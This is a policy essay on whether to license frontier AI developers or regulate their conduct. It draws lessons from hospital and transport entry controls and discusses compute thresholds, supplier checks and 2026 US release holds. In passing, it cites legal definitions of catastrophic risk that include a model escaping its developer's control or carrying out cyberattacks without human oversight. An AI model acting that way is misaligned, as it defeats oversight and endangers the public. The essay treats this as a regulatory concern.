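# Licensing frontier AI developers or regulating their conduct: what hospital and transport entry controls show

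## Controlling entry and regulating conduct

A government can regulate a dangerous business by controlling who may enter it or by setting rules for how everyone in it must behave. An entry control bans an activity for everyone except those the state has admitted. In many cities, for example, nobody may drive a taxi without a permit. A conduct rule applies to everyone who does the activity, as a speed limit applies to every driver, and newcomers may start whenever they like as long as they follow it. Most industries are subject to some mix of the two.

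Since 2023 legislators, AI companies and academics have argued about whether to govern the most capable AI systems by controlling entry or by regulating conduct. Much of the argument is about "licensing", a word people use for several quite different arrangements, so two people who both favour it may agree on very little. American hospitals, airlines, trucking firms and taxis spent decades under entry controls, and economists have studied the results. Whether those results apply to AI depends on the kind of licence.

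### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. That level changes every few months, and companies need a criterion they can measure, so lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. For example, *California SB 53* (2025), enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one that a developer trained on broad data for general use with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's copy of the law. The heavier duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

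Computation is a rough proxy for capability. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford (2023) point out that better algorithms can give a smaller model the abilities of a large one while keeping it below the threshold. Companies can also design products to stay below a threshold, as the chipmaker Nvidia did when it built slower chips for China to comply with an American export limit. California's legislators anticipated the problem and required a state department to review the definition every year from January 2027. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) defends a threshold on other grounds. She argues that it marks the limit of the government's knowledge, which may or may not be where the danger starts.

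Three stages of such a model's life matter to a regulator. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusts the network's numerical weights. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model it has not released, for instance to write code or do research. Release gives outsiders access, either through a paid service or by letting them download the weights. A rule that applies to one stage can miss the others. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a model used only by its developer does not count as deployed. The law covers internal use through separate duties. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state a summary of their assessments, by default every three months. Guha and colleagues noted that fine-tuning, clever prompting or a connection to other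 software can increase a model's abilities after release.

Very large harms drive the licensing debate. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere. The Washington think tank CSIS compared nine frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found similar thresholds in all the current American bills, while the European Union adds harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

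The choice between licensing developers and regulating their conduct depends partly on the size of the possible harm. A fine deters a company that expects to survive and be able to pay it. It does much less to prevent a disaster whose damage no company could pay for, which is the basic argument for requiring developers to get permission first. Experts disagree about how seriously to take such risks. Hadfield observes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Prize with Yann LeCun for their work on machine learning, want governments to act immediately against existential risks that LeCun considers ridiculous.

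### What the state controls, and when it acts

"Licensing" combines the question of what the state controls with the question of when it acts. The state could control the company, a particular training run, the finished model or its release to the public. It can act beforehand, by giving or withholding permission, or afterwards, by punishing those who broke a rule. If the law requires permission, a model can't be used until the regulator decides, so a slow or timid regulator holds back useful products. If the law relies on penalties, such a regulator lets harmful products through, because the model is already in use while the regulator decides.

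This section uses four terms. Registration requires a developer to identify itself to the state, which cannot refuse a complete form. A developer licence permits a company to train frontier models, and the state can refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Release approval permits a developer to make one particular model available. A conduct rule governs how developers act, for example by making them test for certain dangers, without requiring them to get permission. It can still set a deadline. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model, but no official has to read the report before deployment.

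Official labels are a poor guide to whether a scheme is registration or licensing. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, and Hadfield lists that scheme among the examples of registration. Guha and colleagues class it as a licence in all but name, because the agency weighs the costs and benefits of each pesticide before approving it. They seem to be right, since the important difference is whether the official can refuse approval.

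### Registration as an alternative to licensing

Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models in July 2023, as the first licensing plans were circulating. They argued that the state can hardly regulate what it cannot see, and that private companies hold most of the knowledge about these models as trade secrets. A developer wishing to deploy a frontier model in the country would tell the government the model's number of parameters, the computation used to train it, the amount and sources of its training data, the tests the company ran, and what the company knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any review. The government would keep the disclosures confidential, and its staff would use them to work out what further rules, if any, were worth having.

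The government would enforce registration by penalizing businesses that buy a model, or services built on it, without checking that its registration is valid, much as employers must check that a new hire may legally work. This would give foreign developers a reason to register too. The government would also have what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If one developer's disclosures revealed a dangerous capability, the government could suspend a model's registration, and the model's commercial customers would have to stop using it.

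The power to suspend registrations makes the scheme stronger but less purely a registry. A state that can suspend a registration the day after it is made has much of a licensor's power, even if it cannot refuse the registration, so the grounds for suspension would matter a great deal. The customer check also has a gap, because a model that a developer keeps for its own use has no customers.

Guha and colleagues question whether anyone would verify the forms. The United States already requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a public registry. One study of a sample of trials found almost 55% in violation, despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day, and officials avoided punishing anyone. But Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

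New York has already enacted a limited form of entry control. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 unless they have a current disclosure statement on file. This is weaker than a licence because the office that receives the statement has no ground under the provision for rejecting a complete one. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so the state will learn from it who the developers are but not what their models can do. The penalty for failing to file is up to $1,000 a day, which is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that Hadfield gives as the cost of training a frontier model.

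### Fitness tests and need tests

A state that can refuse entry needs a reason for refusing. The regulator may use a fitness test to decide whether the applicant can do the activity safely, or a need test to decide whether the market needs another supplier. A firm with a spotless safety record can fail a need test because the market already has enough suppliers.

American trucking law once contained both a fitness test and a need test in a single sentence. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935, as the U.S. Supreme Court quoted it, required a new carrier to be "fit, willing, and able" to perform the service, and, as the need test, required the service to meet "the present or future public convenience and necessity". Congress had applied the need test to railways in 1920, according to *Entry Control in Surface Transport*. American law also applied it to new airlines.

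*Convenience and Necessity* (Chandler, 1967) quotes a 1928 statement by the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that ran the trucking system, that states required such certificates "not so much with a view to safety" as to exclude "unnecessary and wasteful competition". In 1936 the commission set out the questions it would ask an applicant, none of which concerned brakes or drivers: whether the new service would answer a public demand, whether existing carriers could meet that demand just as well, and whether the newcomer could operate without harming existing carriers in a way contrary to the public interest.

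A need test also gives existing firms a role in the proceedings, since they are the ones who can show that the public already has enough service. Chandler, who chaired one of the commission's licensing boards and supported entry control, reported that the board for uncontested cases granted 194 applications in January 1967 and denied four. When an existing carrier objected, the applicant was usually well advised to prove that the carrier's service was inadequate.

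Certificates of need in health care work on the same principle. A certificate of need is state permission to open or expand a health facility or service, and the applicant must show that the community needs it. *Certificate-of-Need Laws*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group that opposes these laws, notes that officials typically do not try to assess whether providers are qualified. That fairly describes the core of the system, but not every state's rules. The Washington State Hospital Association says the review there also covers quality of care and finances, and an older text from the Maine Legislature lists the applicant's ability to run the service lawfully alongside "public need".

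Congress has dropped the need test for domestic air service but kept a fitness test, under which the U.S. Department of Transportation examines a new airline's managers, finances and readiness to obey the law, and continues to monitor the airline afterwards. The department can also revoke the licence, as it did with Boston-Maine Airways after the company's general counsel filed forged financial documents. It reasoned that senior managers had either failed to supervise the application or known about the false figures and kept quiet. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2009), found the forgery sufficient grounds to reject the airline's challenge.

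Most AI licensing proposals would test a developer's fitness. The developer would have to show that it tests its models, manages risks and reports incidents, and its competitors would have no formal say in whether the market has room for it. Under the hospital laws and the old transport controls, entry depended on whether a new service was needed. A finding that those rules kept out competent rivals therefore does not show that a safety examination for AI developers would do the same.

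Fitness tests and need tests differ less in practice than on paper. Proving fitness costs money, which is a heavier burden for a small company. A regulator who wanted to slow the whole field down might also refuse a competent applicant, which would be close to applying a need test. At least one bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, could be used that way. It would require a federal permit for work on "advanced" AI and let a cabinet secretary decide what "advanced" means (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

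The table sorts six arrangements this way. A taxi medallion is a permit to run one cab, and the city issues a limited number of them.

| Arrangement | What the state controls | When it acts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's licence | A person | Before the first flight in command | Fitness |
| Drug approval | A product | Before sale | Fitness, applied to the drug |
| Certificate of need | A facility or service | Before opening or expansion | Need |
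| Taxi medallion | The number of cabs | Before the cab takes fares | Need, which the city settles in advance with a cap |
| Developer licence | A company | Before training | Fitness, in most proposals |
| Published safety framework | A company's conduct | Afterwards, by penalty | None at entry |

People debating these arrangements often raise two dangers. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Entrenchment is the protection of firms already in a market from new rivals. Either can occur without the other. For example, an honest regulator can entrench existing firms by setting an entry test that is very expensive to pass.

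### From the 2023 calls for licensing to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license powerful AI models, and senators and researchers soon proposed their own versions. Critics, including Guha and colleagues, replied that such rules could favour the companies already in the lead. Enthusiasm then faded. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called "much narrower than its predecessor". The Trump administration also began removing AI rules. According to CSIS, a model called Mythos revived the question. Its developer, Anthropic, restricted access to it in April 2026 because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House considered a compulsory review of new models but settled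 in June for a voluntary one. The same month, it barred people without US citizenship from using Mythos and a sister model, Fable. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a July statement asking for the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides. In August a group of senators complained, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), that federal oversight had become unpredictable and its standards opaque. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, one of which would require approval before any advanced model's release.

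## How a licence to train frontier models would work

No American law yet requires frontier AI developers to hold a licence. Proposals since 2023 share an outline but differ on what should trigger the requirement and how much a licensed company may do.

### Four proposals

In May 2023, Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the licence away from companies that broke its safety standards, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). An agency would struggle to apply that test before training, when there are no capabilities to measure, and later proposals have mostly used quantities that are easier to measure.

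Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. They compared the deployment licence to drug approval, but thought it might be inadequate alone because thieves can steal a model before its release and some companies may never release their models. They wrote that licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities and could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

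That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that wanted to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. As Guha and colleagues describe it, a company would have to register its models, test them before deployment, report incidents and submit to audits. It would have to register a model it was still developing, but the licence would be for deployment.

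ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later plan from a group campaigning against superintelligence, goes furthest. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Large data centres would need a compute licence, and companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence. ControlAI would also ban some things, including AI that surpasses humans at general tasks and AI that improves other AI. The plan therefore does more than test a company's fitness, because even a fully competent company could not get permission to build a superintelligence. The leading developers would probably be in breach from the start of the ban on AI that improves other AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that developers increasingly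 use their AI systems to build the next version.

OpenAI's more recent proposal, *a blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), builds instead on state laws such as SB 53, which does not require a licence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to write those state laws into federal law, bar the states from adding their own, and strengthen the federal centre that evaluates models.

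### The application

The state could license the company, as it licenses an airline, or each training run, as a city issues building permits. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes several arrangements. A company might get one licence before it begins and keep it by meeting conditions through training and deployment, or it might need a separate licence for each stage. In Smith's example of separate licences, Microsoft would hold one for the data centre, and OpenAI would hold one to train a model there and later apply for another to offer the model to customers. A government could also license only deployment and refuse the licence if the company had trained the model carelessly, but this would not address theft of the model during training.

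A developer that hasn't started training has no model to test, so the regulator has to judge the company. Drug regulators, by contrast, can review trial results when a company seeks approval.

Security is probably the easiest thing to judge. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model without going through licensing. Smith would require developers to limit access to the weights, guard against disloyal staff and train only in secure facilities. Toner and Fist, who ran a series of workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, considered security the requirement closest to being ready for law, because existing standards for secure software largely apply.

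The applicant would also have to show that it could find out what its model can do. Developers usually save copies of a model partway through training and can test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought it premature to write particular tests into law because experts had not agreed on a set. They suggested requiring developers to report the tests they already ran and making the good ones mandatory later. Anderljung and colleagues would expect a risk assessment before each new run and a register of safety incidents. ControlAI would also ask for a plan to shut the system down.

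Smith considers three options for the regulator. It could be part of the Commerce Department, which has experience with AI testing and export controls, or the Energy Department, which has the national laboratories, large computers and long experience protecting nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. ControlAI prefers an independent commission whose members the President would nominate and the Senate confirm, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Fees from the regulated companies could fund it.

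None of these authors sets a deadline for the decision, which is a serious omission, although Smith thinks speed may be the agency's most important quality. The median review of a standard drug application in the United States took 10.1 months in 2018, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite, and between 1986 and 1992 the median for standard and priority applications was 2.8 years. Even ten months is long in a field where the frontier advances every few months. The law would also have to specify what happens when the agency misses the deadline. An understaffed agency would let every applicant through if approval were automatic, and would stop the whole industry if refusal were.

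### Conditions, checks and revocation

Because the regulator decides before the model exists, much of the protection has to come from conditions on the licence. The developer would test the model at set points during training and act on the results. Anderljung and colleagues sketch how release might depend on the results. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps a year. If a model had both dangerous and safe uses, the developer could release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on users. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk enough, it would keep the model from the public, protect it from theft and consider deleting it.

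Someone must then check that the company does all this. Anderljung and colleagues would let the regulator demand documents, inspect sites and order audits, and would protect employees who report problems. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, included permits and hardware monitoring in its model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). The revised bill, *Model Legislation* (2025), relies on independent private auditors to support permit decisions. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk assessors. A licence could make such access compulsory, so that a company could not withdraw it after a bad report.

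Experience with drug approval suggests that licence conditions need a lot of policing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised, even though the FDA is a large and experienced agency. Close oversight also takes many staff. In banking, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in May 2022.

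Revocation is the most severe penalty, so the regulator might rarely use it. A developer that lost its licence would have to stop training, but its existing models would still be on its computers and in its customers' products. Shutting those down would require a separate power, which ControlAI would give to a board of experts. A regulator might hesitate to cut off a model that thousands of businesses depended on. Suspending permission for the next training run is a more credible threat because it would hurt the company without disrupting its customers.

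### Making suppliers refuse unlicensed runs

A developer might try to train a model without applying for a licence. The state could require chip suppliers to check for one, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips working together, and most developers rent or buy them from a few suppliers. A cloud company would verify who its customer was, ask what a large order was for, and refuse to start a run above the threshold without a valid licence number. It would also add up the customer's use over time, since a developer might split one run into several orders. Toner and Fist compare this to splitting bank transfers to stay below the $10,000 level at which American banks must report them. ControlAI also proposes that data centres track their hardware. If chip makers could sell large quantities only to licensed data centres, a developer could not avoid the check by building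 its own.

ControlAI would require a compute licence for any data centre capable of more than 10^17 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used for training from 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic common in training, so a hundred of them would reach the limit. Many universities and mid-sized companies would need a licence. A data centre at the limit would need more than three years at full speed to complete 10^25 operations, but ten such centres together could do it in about four months. ControlAI presumably set the limit low to stop developers from combining many small centres.

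Toner and Fist warn that heavy duties on large data centres might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, where a regulator would find it harder to detect them. They favour lighter duties for suppliers, mainly checking the identity of their largest customers and getting statements of what those customers plan to do. Developers could also train abroad, so supplier checks would work much better if the other countries with large data centres adopted them too.

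### China's filing system

China already runs a permission system for generative AI, but it covers public services and does not cover training. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, officials review the documents and try out the model, and the provider must wait for their acceptance before a full public launch. The Chinese term for this filing, *bei'an*, suggests putting something on record, but because officials can hold a service back, the process is closer to release approval than to registration. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

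A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the providers test. It lists 31 risks, ranging from undermining state power to discrimination and the violation of privacy. A provider has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of a random sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of another set on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing by making the model avoid every delicate subject. In a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

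These tests cover what a chatbot writes and set no pass mark for abilities such as breaking into computer systems. The Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China. The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch. We can learn little from it about whether a government could judge a company's fitness to train a frontier model, because these rules don't require officials to do that.

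### The compute threshold

Everything so far assumes that the state can tell which training runs need a licence, but the compute threshold that legislators chose is already failing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If California's threshold had triggered a licence requirement, Anthropic could still have trained those models without one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed how developers might measure progress in order to slow it down.

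Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would miss some strong models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

A lower threshold would help for a while. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, matching it after t years would take about 10^26 / 6^t operations. The table also shows how many H100 chips could do that work in 90 days at full speed. Chips run much slower than that in real training, so the actual numbers would be higher, but they would fall at the same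 rate.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About 13,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 2,100 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 360 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 60 |

At this rate, cutting the threshold tenfold would keep it effective for about 15 more months. Within three years the run would also fit into a data centre too small to need ControlAI's compute licence, so the suppliers would no longer see it either. This calculation is rough, because sixfold is an average that may not last and a developer gets the full benefit only if it knows the best methods, which leading companies keep secret. But efficiency gains would have to slow enormously for a fixed threshold to last a decade.

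Toner and Fist identified a deeper difficulty in 2023. "Frontier" can mean the most advanced models at a given time, or all models above some level of danger. If the most advanced developers keep using more computation, a regulator has to raise the threshold over time to follow them, but it has to lower the threshold to keep covering models as dangerous as today's, and the number of licences then grows quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator could examine a handful of frontier models closely, but probably not hundreds.

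A spending trigger avoids part of this problem. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. It could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development. Efficiency gains would not exempt the present leaders, because their spending is rising fast. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But a spending trigger could miss a small company with a good idea. Guha and colleagues make this point about a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would have licensed only platforms with many users and high sales. OpenAI, for example, was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

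A trigger based on a model's capabilities would track the danger most closely, but the regulator can measure those capabilities only after some training. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers can follow it during the run, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits that would use it. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to Radar Digital, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which would bring new risks.

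The best arrangement would probably require a licence for any company whose spending passed a certain level. The regulator would then use test results from the company's current model to decide how closely to watch the next one. A low compute threshold could also cover smaller companies attempting unusually large training runs. The system would still miss some dangerous models, particularly if a small developer copied the leaders' methods cheaply.

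### Objections and replies

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that governments can copy drug regulation. They explain that the FDA requires testing and can veto a drug, and that this works because a drug is a fixed product with familiar dangers. Doctors have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability from trials. But a developer or customer can alter an AI model after approval, and the model's worst effects may be ones nobody has imagined, while testers mostly look for dangers they can already think of. Similarly, financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

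Carpenter and Ezell partly answer their own criticism by noting that American drug regulation developed in stages. The 1906 law let officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market, Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could build up their methods in the same way. But this would mean learning from accidents, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the first one might be catastrophic. Their criticism also applies more to release approval, which the MONITOR Act would introduce, than to a licence for the developer. An inspector can already check whether a company guards its weights, but it is much harder to establish whether the finished model is safe. A developer licence that depended on proof of the model's safety would have the same problem as drug-style approval.

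Guha and colleagues doubt that the government has the staff to run a licensing system. It would have to hire experts whom AI companies also want, and decide when an update changes a model so much that the developer must apply again. The FDA approves some future changes to AI medical devices in advance, but those devices have narrow uses and a frontier model has many. Licensing companies instead of models would reduce the work, since a few dozen companies might produce the hundreds of models that Kumar and Manning forecast. The government would still need experts to understand the test results.

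The Brookings article argues that licensing would protect established AI companies from competition. Its author chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the use of radio frequencies, and saw broadcasters gradually turn licences meant to serve the public into protection for their own businesses. But a radio licence necessarily keeps others out, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, while a state could license every competent AI developer that applied. This weakens the analogy, though the cost of applying might still favour large companies. The author also expects "pirate AI" from people who modify freely downloadable models, much as pirate radio stations broadcast without a licence. This seems the more damaging criticism, because no training licence could recall models that are already public.

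A rule requiring permission to publish a model would also face a free-speech challenge in the United States, where courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. In the nearest precedent, from the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

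Defenders of licensing can answer that nobody reads model weights the way programmers read source code, to learn from one another. The Bernstein panel itself accepted that much software expresses nothing. Courts have not settled how this applies to AI models. The objection is most serious for rules that stop a developer from posting weights online. It is weaker for a licence to train, since running a data centre looks more like operating machinery than like speaking. Clear criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal would make any licence easier to defend. A condition that stopped researchers from publishing their training methods would be much harder to defend, because people write and read research papers to exchange ideas.

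## Government approval of model releases in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a new model from the general public because the federal government had told or asked them to. Congress had passed no law requiring approval, and President Trump had just signed an order disclaiming any compulsory licence. Officials had to improvise, so the episode shows how government approval can work without a statute defining it.

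### The executive order of 2 June

The administration had considered something stricter. That spring Kevin Hassett, who directs the president's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but pulled it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

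Most of the order he did sign, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with defending computer systems. One section gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic espionage, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". A developer could ask whether an unreleased model was covered and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would choose together. Under its last clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

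Trump probably could not have made the review compulsory on his own. Another article in Just Security argued that the courts would immediately block a permit scheme with no plausible basis in a statute.

### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later the government used a different power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June, three days after the public launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days later, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

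The letter did create a licence requirement, but for exports. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. Anthropic could therefore serve foreign customers without a licence on Friday morning but needed one by that evening.

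The legal basis was doubtful. One regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and named no such use. It's also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares these answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The department's rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the country as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

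Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers. Rozenshtein found the department's authority plausible and has suggested that some individual answers might count as controlled technology. That theory might support a narrower order, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers.

### GPT-5.6, the August framework and the September accord

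Anthropic's models were still offline on 26 June when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events in detail and treats the July clearance as the point when government approval became established practice.

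Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says that the government used its voluntary system to shape the release of two models within weeks. But the agencies had until 1 August to design that system and reportedly finished early that month, so officials were holding models back before they had settled the rules.

The administration finished the framework but had still not published it by 13 October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a participating developer could share a model with a foreign government. A new company planning its first frontier model could not look up what the government would expect.

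On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may have to start without them. Although no statute backs these commitments, they resemble conduct rules more than a licence.

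### What makes this a licence, and what it lacks

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. In practice, officials could refuse permission, since they took Anthropic's Fable off the market and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI was legally free to ignore the request to delay, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Two cases in one month are a small sample, and a bolder company might have released its model anyway. Officials controlled only release, since neither company needed permission to train its next model.

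The benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished, whereas a licensing statute would normally set out what an applicant must show. The order also defines covered models solely by their hacking abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone design a biological virus would apparently fall outside it. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's complaint as enormous power with no legal framework governing when or by what standard to use it.

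The order also sets no deadline for a decision. The government can get access to a model no more than 30 days before other partners do, but officials don't have to reach a decision in that time, and the model isn't automatically cleared when the time runs out. OpenAI waited 12 days for a broad launch, much less than the ten months of a typical drug review, but it could not have known in advance how long it would wait.

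The government also gave no public reasons for the June shutdown. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June.

A court challenge would have been difficult. The June order gives no one rights they can enforce against the government. The export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law companies use to ask judges to overturn arbitrary agency decisions, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Lawsuits are also usually slow. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that online access to a model is not an export, but public access to Fable returned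 a week later.

OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request. This weakens the argument that courts would stop an unauthorised permit scheme, because judges can act only if somebody sues. A company that will want the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to sue.

### Favouritism and the case for speed

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries most about favouritism. A president could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's, perhaps after his family had invested in the favoured company. Before an election, he could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. Officials could also secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. These examples are hypothetical, but the think tank argues that outsiders would have trouble finding out if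 such things happened.

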